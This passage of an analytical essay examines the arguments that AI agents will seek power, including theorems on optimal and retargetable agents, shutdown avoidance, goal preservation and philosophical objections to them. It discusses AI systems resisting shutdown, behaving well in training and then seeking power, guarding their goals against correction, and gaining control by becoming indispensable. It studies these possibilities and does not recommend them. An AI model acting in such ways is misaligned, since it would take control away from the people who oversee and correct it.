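Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, used split-brain cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to argue that personal identity is not what matters in survival. On his view, a person's continued existence consists only of physical and psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, and these come in degrees. Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who will one day inherit large estates. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he expects his ideals to fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to. He treats his older self almost as an opponent. He plans far ahead and protects his goal because he doubts that it is stable.

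Robert Kurzban, an evolutionary psychologist, also divides the mind at a single moment. In *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010), he argues that it consists of many specialised systems, or *modules*, that evolved for different jobs and don't share all their information. In his account, the part that talks is like a press secretary, who explains decisions without having made them. This fits an episode in which TJ's right hand couldn't arrange four coloured cubes into a square. She said that something was wrong with her vision, but her left hand then quickly built most of the patterns. However, TJ's brain was injured, and psychologists disagree about how far Kurzban's modules describe a healthy mind. People also sometimes notice that they hold two contradictory beliefs and give one up, which requires some exchange between the parts.

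Two other philosophers accept much of this but still think that people can act as unified agents. Michael Bratman argues in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that because people have little time to deliberate and need to coordinate what they do now with what they will do later, they adopt partly worked-out plans and treat them as settled unless something important changes. A woman who decides in March to attend a conference in June doesn't reconsider every morning. She rules out going to a wedding on the same weekend and turns to working out how to get to the conference. To plan this way, she needs intentions that are consistent with one another and a willingness to take the necessary steps, but not a utility function that ranks everything she could ever want.

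Christine Korsgaard answered Parfit in a 1989 paper, "Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency". She imagines that the two halves of a person's brain disagree about what to do and that each sends its own orders to the limbs. The body would then accomplish nothing, so the halves have to agree. People have to act, each with only one body, so they must settle conflicts among their motives whether or not a single self lies underneath. To carry out anything that takes time, a person must also identify with whoever will finish it. For Korsgaard, people achieve unity by acting, and they can do it well or badly.

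The experiments fit Bratman's and Korsgaard's accounts better than they fit the view that a person is a perfect planner or a mere collection of parts. People contradict themselves when pricing bets, but usually correct the contradiction once they see it. They give in to temptation, but also arrange their affairs to give in less often. As Korsgaard allows, people unify themselves only partly, and some do so much more than others.

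Neither philosopher's reasoning carries over to AI automatically. Korsgaard's depends on having one body, but a language model can run as thousands of copies that act in different places without getting in each other's way, so nothing comparable forces the copies to agree. Bratman's carries over more easily, because any system that works on a long project with limited time to think could benefit from settled plans. But it supports unity only within a project and doesn't show that the system would have a goal that outlasts the project.

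### A template from economics

The agent in the argument for power-seeking has one utility function, never reverses a preference merely because time has passed, and has no unresolved inner conflicts. That describes the ideal decision-maker of economic theory much better than it describes any person. Omohundro himself predicts that self-improving systems will come to behave like rational economic agents. Critics therefore have a stronger case if they accuse the argument of *idealisation*, or assuming an agent more consistent than any that people have observed, than if they accuse it of assuming a human-like one.

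The ideal may still come from thinking about humans, since economists had human choosers in mind, but it could also describe AI. Engineers might build AI that is closer to this ideal than humans are, or further from it, and evidence about gamblers and epilepsy patients can't show which.

People are only partly unified agents, so sceptics can't argue that machines will lack unified agency because they are unlike people. Defenders of the power-seeking arguments also can't cite people as proof that general intelligence brings a coherent utility function, because people don't have one, even though they are the most capable general planners known outside AI.

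### A powerful species of mostly unambitious individuals

Human beings nevertheless hold enormous power over other animals. They decide which forests stay standing and which species live on farms. So creatures with inconsistent preferences and divided minds can collectively gain control over less capable ones, and an AI system's incoherence does not by itself guarantee safety.

The human species is not an agent, and it never chose to dominate other species. Over thousands of generations, people hunted, cleared land and improved their tools for immediate reasons, and other animals lost their independence as a result. This history supports a modest version of the pursuit claim, that capable agents gather resources for ordinary purposes. It is not an example of the catastrophic pursuit claim, because no human being set out to disempower the animals. This is only partly reassuring for anyone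 worried about AI, since the animals were disempowered anyway. The comparison with AI is also loose because no animal designed human beings, tested them before release or could retrain them when they misbehaved.

Individuals seem quite different from the species. Many people seek modest kinds of power, such as savings, qualifications or some influence at work, but few try to rule others or, in Thorstad's example, rob banks, though nearly everyone would find the money useful. So the ability to plan and the usefulness of power do not reliably lead people to seek as much power as possible. Anyone who expects them to have that effect in AI has to explain what would be different.

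Several things might stop people from trying to seize power. In the terms of Carlsmith's formula, a person who considers it faces a tiny chance of success and a severe penalty for failure. Most people would also hate what they had to do on the way, and would rather not risk their families, friends and work. If people hold back mainly because they would probably fail, their restraint is a poor guide to the behavior of an AI that would probably succeed. It is a better guide if their main reason is that they don't want to dominate anyone, though only to an AI that training has given similar attitudes.

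We can't easily use human history to decide between these explanations, because very few people have ever had a good chance of seizing absolute power. Dictators who fought for power are a biased sample, since most of them must have wanted it badly. Hereditary monarchs are a somewhat fairer sample, because they received power without having to want it. Some of them conquered their neighbours, while Louis XVI of France seems to have been happiest hunting and making locks.

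## What the optimality theorems assume about the agent

Several researchers have tried to prove the informal argument for power-seeking mathematically. Their proofs help in this dispute because they make the assumptions about the agent explicit, so anyone can remove one and check whether the result still holds. The best-known proofs are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021. They cite LeCun among the critics who suspect anthropomorphism, and reply that power-seeking tendencies arise "not from anthropomorphism, but from certain graphical symmetries" in the agent's environment.

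### The model and its measure of power

Turner and colleagues use a *Markov decision process*, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts one step at a time. It has four ingredients:

- a finite set of *states*, each a complete description of the situation at one moment;
- a finite set of *actions*, with the probability that each action leads from one state to another;
- a *reward function*, which gives every state a number and stands for the agent's goal;
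- a discount factor, written γ, which sets how patient the agent is.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its value is the discounted total of the rewards an agent collects by following it. An *optimal* policy has the highest possible value wherever the agent starts. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents, and they do not specify how an agent would find one.

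Power, in their definition, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Let *V*(*s*) be the value, starting from state *s*, of the optimal policy for a reward function *R*. It measures how well an agent with that goal could do from there. Power is an average of this quantity over many reward functions, with two adjustments:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

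Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state receives that state's reward forever. The reward averages 1/2, so the agent's power there is 1/2. If the agent can instead pick the better of two states and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With three states to pick from, its power is 3/4.

One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power. This definition is broad enough to include a robot that avoids shutdown and gains only a second room to stand in. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers other agents.

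An agent can be optimal without seeking power. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment where going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3. Going north-east is still optimal with probability 2/3, because for most goals the more powerful state is a detour.

### Counting the orderings of rewards

The main theorems are about what "most" reward functions favour. Because there are infinitely many reward functions, Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any one of them and considering every way of reassigning its numbers to the states. They call the resulting set of reward functions an *orbit*. "Most" reward functions favour one action over another if, in every orbit, at least as many favour the first as favour the second.

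For example, a robot at a fork can go left and be shut down, or go right into a hallway with three rooms, where it must choose one and stay there for good. The four end states have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, the hallway has no reward, and the robot is so patient that only its end state matters. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them and one of the rooms does in the other 18, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in 75% of cases.

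The robot's patience matters because the rooms are one step further away than shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.9, 18 orderings still favour avoiding shutdown. With a factor of 0.6, the number falls to 12, because getting 3 from shutdown is now better than waiting for a 4. With a factor of 0.4, it falls to 6.

Nothing in this example makes shutdown unpleasant. By the same count, 18 of the 24 orderings favour not ending up in the first room. Turner and colleagues prove in general that very patient optimal agents tend not to end up staying in any particular state. Shutdown differs from other states because the agent can't leave it. A robot can pass through the first room if the doors allow it, but it can avoid *staying* shut down only by never being shut down. In the video game Pac-Man, running into the nearby ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while surviving leads to thousands of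 possible futures. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, although few resemble the game's scoring.

The theorems guarantee only that the side with more options wins at least half of the contested orderings, not 75% as in the example. They also apply to a pair of actions only if the possible futures after one include a copy of the possible futures after the other. Many pairs don't meet this condition, which is most likely to hold when the choice is irreversible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly argues that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks an agent's options, so the usefulness of power does not help predict what the agent will do. Prediction becomes easier if the agent has a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

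### What the 2021 model assumes and leaves out

The model contains no fear, self-image, survival instinct or wish to dominate, so LeCun's objection about evolved drives doesn't apply to the proofs. But the model does assume most of what a critic of the unified planner would object to.

The theorems assume a unified agent, because one policy chooses every action. They also assume a demanding form of coherent preferences. The agent's utility is a discounted sum of rewards for individual states, so it can't care about how it reached a state unless the description of the state includes that. The agent persists, since the same policy acts until shutdown, but it needs no memory because the current state already contains everything relevant. Its goal is perfectly stable because no action can alter the reward function, so the model can't represent Omohundro's book-loving system defending itself against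 the arsonist.

The model lets researchers adjust only one of the five properties, the long horizon. Some of the theorems hold for every discount factor, but they require symmetries that real environments rarely have. The results for more realistic environments concern agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, the extreme case of patience.

The theorems also assume that the agent knows which state it is in and what every action would lead to. Turner and colleagues point out that their definition of power oddly implies that you have the power to win the lottery, because some policy has you choose the winning ticket. They suggest an alternative measure that uses the best policy the agent *knows about*. In their example, an environment has five end states, but two of them lie behind actions so rare that a learner would almost never find them. With random rewards between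 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing has a power of 1/2, one that has found three end states has 3/4, and one that knows all five has 5/6. By this measure, an agent with incomplete knowledge can gain power by learning, without changing anything in the world.

In this model, the 2021 theorems prove a version of the usefulness claim. The pursuit claim follows only because Turner and colleagues consider agents that always do what is best for their goals. They acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that the theorems do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

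### Decision-makers that do not optimise

The most important extension, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), drops the assumption of an ideal agent. It covers any procedure that takes an input, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever an input leads to an outcome in the first set, rearranging that input could lead to an outcome in the second.

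If *n* different rearrangements do this, and they never produce the same input twice, then at least *n* times as many inputs lead to the second set as to the first. The proof counts the inputs that the rearrangements produce. In the robot example, 6 orderings favour shutdown. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of each of the three rooms in turn gives three new orderings for each of the 6. These 18 orderings are all different, and each favours a room. The 2022 theorem therefore guarantees the three-to-one ratio, which the 2021 theorems did not.

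Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to several odd ways of playing a simplified Pac-Man, in which the game ends with death, a cherry or an apple. One player picks an ending at random and survives two times out of three. Another takes a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1. A third always runs into the ghost and dies, whatever its input. The theorem covers the first two players but not the third, because nobody can redirect it.

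The random player has no preferences, so the theorem doesn't require coherent ones. But it would be strange to call a random choice power-seeking, and the theorem would matter little if it covered only such cases. In Turner and Tadepalli's more interesting version, the agent picks a destination at random and then carries out a plan to reach it. They compare this to driving to a randomly chosen place, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random. A driver who chooses places this way may have no stable preferences among them, but will still fill the tank and avoid crashes on the way to most of them.

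The tendency to survive also depends on the time horizon. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player can begin with any of five actions. Suppose that only climbing down the ladder keeps the player alive. A procedure whose input redirects the first action will choose one of the other four for most inputs, and the player will die. The tendency to survive appears only if the input redirects what happens much later. Turner and Tadepalli look at the screen after 1,000 steps, when far more screens are possible if the player has left the first room. They consider a system less worrying, but also less useful, if people can redirect its immediate actions but not its final outcomes.

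"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" treats retargetability in trained AI as a property of the training process, and power-seeking as a property of the policy that results. One example is DQN, an early deep-learning method for playing Atari games, which explores too poorly to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge under any of the reward functions considered. Changing the reward therefore can't redirect it to other rooms, but it can redirect a method able to explore three more rooms. If a key is worth more points than a sword, that method produces a player that stays in the first room and takes the key. Training with the two values swapped produces a player that leaves to get the sword.

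Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because people want methods that can teach a system many different tasks. If they are right, the theorem's assumption describes something developers are trying to achieve, and doesn't depend on comparing AI with people. The theorem also needs an assumption about which inputs are likely. Turner later stressed, in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, that such results always depend on how an AI selects its plans.

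### Goals compatible with training

The first two papers count over rearrangements of rewards or inputs, regardless of what the designers intended, but developers train AI systems to behave in particular ways. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023), both at DeepMind, ask whether the result still holds after training. They consider the *training-compatible goal set*, which is every reward function under which all of the agent's actions during training would have been the best ones.

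The video game CoinRun shows why the set can contain several goals. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent with the goal of getting the coin would have behaved the same way as one with the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then place a trained agent in a new situation, where one action shuts it down and the others do not. The agent has never visited any of the states it can now reach, so their rewards had no effect on its behavior in training, and any rearrangement of those rewards gives another training-compatible goal. If the agent's goal favors shutdown, swapping the rewards for shutdown and for a state that the agent can visit repeatedly produces a goal that favors staying on. If *n* such states are available, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the relevant goals favor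 avoiding shutdown. This minimum is 75% for three states and 99% for ninety-nine.

The way the theorems model shutdown makes avoiding it even more attractive. In the 2021 model, an agent receives the shutdown state's reward forever, but in the 2023 model it receives that reward only once. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in an ordinary state forever is worth ten times a single visit. If the agent can reach such a state in one step, shutdown is the better choice only if its reward is more than ten times that state's reward.

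Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, training picks this goal at random from those compatible with training, there are finitely many states and actions, no reward is negative, the discount factor is high, and the new situation can't lead back to any state from training. The random choice is the least realistic of these assumptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes their 2023 result as moving the idealisation from optimality to compatibility with training. That description is generous, because the agent in the proof still acts optimally for whatever goal it has learned. The result therefore requires coherent preferences, which Turner and Tadepalli's result did not.

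| Property | Optimal policies (2021) | Retargetable decision-makers (2022) | Training-compatible goals (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | One policy | One procedure, whatever its internal structure | One policy |
| Coherent preferences | Required | Not required | Required |
| Persistence | The policy acts at every step | Long enough to reach the outcome | The agent must keep returning to a state |
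| Long horizon | Required for the widest results | The input must redirect late outcomes | Required |
| Goal stability | The reward function never changes | One input for the whole process | The learned goal never changes |

### Dreamland

Thorstad raises two technical objections to this way of counting, mainly against the 2021 theorems. In the first, he replaces the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states. An agent can move between any two states in Dreamland but can never leave it. Each state might correspond to an internal process such as counting sheep.

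Suppose the robot's left turn now leads to a Dreamland with nine states, while the right turn still leads to three rooms. A very patient robot goes to the state with the highest of the twelve rewards, which is in Dreamland in 75% of the orderings. By the same calculation that led it to avoid shutdown, the robot now usually shuts itself away in Dreamland, where it is as harmless as it would be switched off.

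Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two bad options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could remove the danger by telling their AI systems about Dreamland. Or they can say that an intelligent agent would see that the nine states are practically alike and value them about equally. In that case, the number of states no longer predicts behavior, and the original argument about shutdown fails too.

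Accepting the first option is less damaging than he suggests. Developers need a system that works until someone tells it to stop, and an agent that prefers Dreamland would abandon its work at the first opportunity. A real Dreamland would also run on computers that somebody could switch off, so an agent that wanted to stay there would have a reason to protect them, which is the problem Dreamland was supposed to solve.

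The second option is a better reply, because it lets defenders count something other than states. The 2022 theorem already allows this, since it considers only rearrangements that produce an allowed input. In their Montezuma's Revenge example, Turner and Tadepalli reward players for the items they hold, not for individual screens. Adding a thousand empty rooms would not attract a player who wanted swords. Similarly, an AI that cared only about the number of paperclips would give all nine Dreamland states the same reward, however many more were added.

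This reply defends the theorem against Dreamland, but it requires an assumption about which features of the world AI systems are likely to care about, and the result of the count depends on that assumption. If many plausible goals concern things outside the computer, and agents can promote them better by continuing to operate, then most of those goals will give agents a reason to avoid shutdown. If training usually produces goals such as "do what the user asked, then stop", they may not. We can't determine from the theorems which of these is right.

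### Whether rearranged values predict behavior

The other objection applies even if the set of states is perfectly chosen. Thorstad considers an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other outcome at 2 or less. The agent will shut itself down because it acts on the values it has, even though most rearrangements of those values would make it avoid shutdown.

The count therefore matters only if it shows how easily the agent might have had other values. Thorstad tests this idea on himself. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would turn him into a robber, but it doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be one. Adding blackmail and murder, at −150 and −500, gives 24 ways to arrange his four values, and 18 of them favour a crime. This is the same 75% as in the shutdown example, and it gives no indication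 of how likely he was to become a criminal.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. In a footnote, they say that some rearrangements may be more likely in practice than others and acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They regard the count as a starting point for someone with no further information about the agent's goal. Thorstad would reply that we do have further information. He thinks a superintelligent AI would need only moderately good moral learning and training data to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

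Krakovna and Kramar's theorem seems to offer a stronger answer, because it takes training into account. But it assumes a random choice, which Thorstad denies. Under this assumption, training has no influence on what an agent values in situations it hasn't met. Real training does have this influence, or trained systems would be useless outside the examples they had seen. Even the CoinRun agent didn't acquire a random goal. It ran to the end of the level, an understandable mistake given that the coin was always there in training. Trained systems can go wrong in new situations, but they do so in patterned ways that a count over all rearrangements doesn't reveal.

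Thorstad's example also has a weakness, because it relies on a human being, whose values come from human genes and a human upbringing. Thorstad needs separate evidence that training gives an AI similarly dependable values. He offers some, including the moral understanding that language models show in conversation. But this evidence is only suggestive, because an agent can understand why robbery is wrong without caring that it is.

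Another reply is that if developers build highly retargetable systems, customers will point them at many different outcomes, so the "nearby" agents with different goals will actually exist. It would then matter that most of a wide range of goals favour avoiding shutdown, even if no single agent could easily have had another agent's values. This reply works only if the goals that customers give their systems resemble the goals counted in the theorems. Customers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards, and many will want a system that stops when they tell it to.

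*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers the most promising reply that doesn't depend on counting possible goals. The paper argues that training could itself strengthen goals that lead to power-seeking. Suppose an AI acquires a broad goal its developers did not intend. If it expects its supervisors to punish bad behavior, it has a reason to behave well during training. It then earns high rewards, and training reinforces the goal that led it to behave well. Once the AI notices that training is over, it can seek power more openly. If this happens, dangerous goals could be common among trained systems even if rare among all possible goals. But the argument assumes an AI that already has a broad goal, plans beyond the end of training and keeps its goal throughout, so it relies on a long horizon and goal stability at least as much as the theorems do.

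## From what is useful to what an AI will pursue

Even if power would help an AI with almost any goal, the AI might not find it worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might well fail. He also imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or improve its own thinking would only delay the milk.

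Some people have told Gallow that seeking power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent AI than for us. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the AI's desires. His answer seems half right. A more capable AI would gain power faster and fail less often, whatever it wanted. But greater ability wouldn't remove any objections it had to what it must do to gain power.

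### Agents with more than one goal

Thorstad bases his bank-robbery example on objections of this kind. He says he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. He has plenty of uses for the money, but he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally compromise on these values, but he wouldn't abandon them even for a great gain.

The usefulness claim is about one goal at a time, but an agent has to choose based on everything it values, so a plan that is excellent for one goal can still be a bad choice overall. Defenders of the pursuit claim therefore have to say what else an AI would value, and how strongly. They could reply that an AI might have only one goal, like the sand-counter, but then they need a reason to expect such an AI.

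### What random desires predict

Gallow also asks how much anyone could predict about a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, without knowing what she wants. He grants that she has desires and always maximises expected utility. He represents her desires as a number for each way the world could turn out, and draws these numbers independently at random from distributions with the same average.

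Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two options, however useful one of them may look. Gallow finds that when Sia has three or more options, or a series of choices, she leans towards leaving less to chance, keeping more choices open and keeping her present desires.

The first of these biases comes from averaging. An option with one certain outcome is worth as much to her as that outcome, which may be a lot or very little. An option that could lead to any of a hundred outcomes is worth an average of a hundred random numbers, which is usually middling, so she seldom likes it best. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three options, her chances of choosing them are 38%, 33% and 29%.

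Suppose a player must take one of ten different prizes. The game offers one each day and ends when she takes it. The first day's prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so nine times in ten she keeps her choices open by waiting.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology. Keeping choices open can even conflict with staying alive. In his example, an agent called Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. All but one of her plans start with pulling the trigger, so if her desires are random, she will probably pull it.

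A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that instrumental convergence is about first steps, not complete sequences of actions. In a simplified version of the example, Sia has ten days to turn a dial, one notch a day. She can instead spend the first day fitting a motor, after which each turn moves the dial ten notches. If we compare one sequence that includes the motor with one that doesn't, random desires favour each equally often. But suppose her goal is to get the dial as close as possible to some position. The motor then gets her closer to every position more than 15 notches away, so for most positions on a large dial her best plan starts with the motor.

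Gallow replied that he didn't know what Sia would do in the commenter's original example. Technology may give her more plans to choose from, which attracts her, but it may also make the results less predictable, which puts her off. The disagreement seems to depend on what her desires are about. The motor is attractive because the goals in the example concern only the dial's final position. If she might care just as much about every detail of how the dial got there, each first move would lead to equally many complete histories, and she would be no more likely to start with the motor than with any other move.

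Gallow deliberately allows for desires about such details. He points out that an AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to stop calculating to repurpose humanity's atoms. Developers mostly ask AI systems for results, which supports the commenter, but they also care how a system gets those results, which supports Gallow.

### Two kinds of power that nobody can rank

Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, is more favourable to the usefulness claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He measures an agent's power by the *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery gives a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and others too, an expected-utility maximiser with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position widens the agent's choice in every direction, as extra money or energy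 might, the agent will almost certainly choose it. It will even accept a small risk of something bad to get it.

Real choices are rarely so simple, because gaining one option usually means losing another. Tarsney proves that for some pairs of positions, no ranking by power would predict which one agents choose. In his example, there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two powers. The first is to rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second is to make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table gives the best expected utility that two agents could get from each power.

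| Agent | Ruling out one outcome | Making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the single bad outcome, while the other wants a better chance of the single good one. Someone who knew which goals training tends to produce might predict which power an AI would choose, but the prediction would depend on that knowledge, not just on the usefulness of power.

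The difficulty disappears for *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can be better for an expected-utility maximiser, however easy or hard to please, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks the usefulness of power predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining almost all of it. Even these agents might not seek it if they expected to do very well without it or if seeking it had serious enough drawbacks. In a world like the present one, where the most powerful individuals cannot hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking power may rule out a quiet private life, the usefulness of power may predict relatively little about what agents will do.

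These results are less reassuring than they may sound. Gallow stresses that an option can be more likely than its rivals and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion favour 500,000,000 over 456,034, for example, but seldom pick either. Tarsney answers that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. He most wants to know how often such an agent would seek power when it would probably fail and failure would be very bad for it. Calculating that requires assumptions about the agent's goals and situation.

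### From some power to permanent control

The catastrophic pursuit claim needs a further step, because an agent can sometimes gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, and they would all defer to anyone who suggested something different. By his definition, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another, but Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent would then have reason to disempower the rest.

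Thorstad argues that theorems about avoiding shutdown don't fill this gap. They would help explain why people couldn't simply switch off an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why it would try. He thinks it would try only if its values were badly wrong in one of two ways. It might care far too little about human disempowerment, or it might value something else so much that it was willing to disempower humanity for it. Small errors aren't enough. For example, an AI that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would be misaligned but harmless.

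Stuart Russell illustrates the danger of a badly chosen goal with a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to test its drugs. Thorstad finds this plausible only for a system that takes its instructions as a bare formula. When he put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. However, a model can understand such reasons without being motivated by them.

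*The Veto Variable* suggests that even an AI that gave weight to human welfare might take control. It would have no reason to kill the people whose welfare it wanted to protect, but it could reduce the chance that they would overrule it by influencing them or making itself indispensable, without harming anyone. People would keep their formal authority but never manage to use it. If this is right, scruples like those in the bank example would have to include respect for people's control over their own affairs. However, the paper states that it identifies an incentive and does not predict behavior, because it does not establish how strong the incentive would be compared with everything else the AI cared about.

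### Danger in the plans or in the choice among them

Some defenders think the argument needs no assumptions about what the AI is like. Rob Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, considers a goal far beyond present human abilities, such as building a fast-running emulation of a human brain. He expects that if someone drew a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans that would achieve the goal, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. The danger, he writes, is "in the task itself". Zack Davis, in a group discussion, called instrumental convergence "a fact about reality (about the space of possible plans), not AI psychology". If they are right, the charge of anthropomorphism fails, because the argument doesn't depend on any claim about the AI's psychology.

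Turner, who worked on the power-seeking theorems, disagrees in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. He points out that instrumental convergence is the claim that most *goals* favour similar actions, while Bensinger's claim is about most *plans* for achieving one difficult goal. Turner calls Bensinger's claim *success-conditioned convergence*, meaning that if an AI achieves something very hard, it probably does so in a dangerous way. He argues that neither claim predicts anything without an assumption about how the AI picks its plan. Picking at random is one such assumption, and an AI that hates lying would pick differently from one that hates people.

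On Turner's view, the world does determine how much chance of success an AI gives up by restricting itself to safe plans. This loss is called the *alignment tax*. If the best plan of any kind would succeed 90% of the time and the best safe plan 70%, the tax is 20 percentage points. Whether an AI accepts that loss depends on the AI. If no safe plan exists, the task is dangerous for anyone to attempt, but if safe plans are easy to find, the danger comes entirely from how the AI chooses.

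A commenter on Turner's post accepted that the choice matters in principle but thought it might matter little in practice, and compared AI plans to gas in two equal containers connected by an open sliding door. Very few arrangements of the gas particles put more than 55% of them on one side, so anyone who shuts the door will almost certainly fail to trap that many there. A device that tracked the particles and moved the door extremely fast could do it, but the rarity of such arrangements still explains why an ordinary person fails. Likewise, if nearly every program that achieves some very hard goal also kills everyone, this might largely explain why a particular AI's attempt would. The commenter took no firm position on whether AI resembles the gas. Turner replied that the danger still depends on the process that generates the programs, and that how much this matters varies with the task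 and its alignment tax.

A made-up example shows when the commenter's comparison would hold. Suppose 999 out of every 1,000 successful plans are dangerous. An AI that accepts the first successful plan it finds will choose a dangerous one 99.9% of the time. An AI that checks each plan perfectly will always choose a safe one, after examining an average of 1,000 plans. But if its check misses just 1% of the dangerous plans, about ten of them will pass for every safe one, and it will still choose a dangerous plan about 91% of the time. In this example, wanting a safe plan helps very little unless the AI can recognise one extremely reliably.

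This calculation assumes that the AI finds plans in proportion to how common they are, which is doubtful. A language model's ideas start from patterns in human writing, where few plans would kill everyone, although this might not make much difference when no human knows how to achieve the goal. A commenter on Bensinger's post similarly argued that training favours simple neural networks, so a random draw from every network that performs well gives the wrong picture of what training produces.

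Turner does not rule out a weaker conjecture, that optimising an AI hard for success might by default make it select dangerous plans, largely because so many successful plans are dangerous. Unlike Davis's claim, this conjecture is partly about training, so researchers could look for evidence by examining which plans trained systems choose.

### Why an agent would guard its goals

Gallow finds more support for goal stability than for anything else on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia will soon choose between two prizes and must first decide whether to change her desires. If she keeps them, she will get the prize she now prefers, and if she changes them, she will get the one her new desires favour. Gallow treats getting a prize with her old desires and getting it with new ones as different results, because she may like or dislike the change itself. If the values she now places on these results are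 random draws from the same range, keeping her desires is the better choice two times in three, because it gives her the better of two results, while changing them gives her a single result that her current desires didn't select.

Keeping a goal does not always help an agent achieve it. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia wants to press the left-hand button as often as possible, but pressing it changes her goal to pressing the right-hand one. If she refused to let her goal change, she could never press the left-hand button.

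Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, make a more general objection. They reject the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals because keeping them makes it better at achieving them. An agent is irrational about means when it has a goal and fails to do something the goal requires. Suppose an AI wants to make paperclips on Monday, drops that goal on Tuesday and makes none on Wednesday. On Wednesday it isn't failing to do anything its goals require, because it no longer wants paperclips. Dropping the goal might still have been a mistake, but about which ends to have rather than about means.

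But the AI could foresee on Monday that dropping the goal would mean fewer paperclips, and this is the usual reason for guarding a goal. One commenter on *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* called the dispute a debate over words, and said the AI systems to fear are those that want something as firmly as Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, whether or not anyone calls that a goal.

Both sides could be right. The rule that an agent must take the necessary means to its goals may not require it to keep those goals. But an agent that judges the whole future by its present values has a reason to keep them anyway. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan quotes a critic who gives three reasons to expect people to build AIs of this kind: "this is roughly how humans are", nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that are different, and current AIs seem to be a bit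 like that. The first reason relies on a comparison with people, and an imperfect one, since people often fail to protect their long-term aims from later temptation. The other two are claims about engineering and existing systems, and don't depend on any resemblance to people.

An agent may also doubt its own goals. *The Veto Variable* applies its argument only to agents that treat their goals as settled and see no value in correction. If an AI treats its current goal as a guess about what people want, it has a reason to let them correct it, as long as their corrections usually improve it.

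### Whether the premise has to be human

For an agent to pursue power because it is useful, the agent must choose plans by how well they serve a goal, and it must have no other values that outweigh the benefit of gaining power. For the catastrophic pursuit claim, the second condition must hold even for plans that would permanently disempower humanity.

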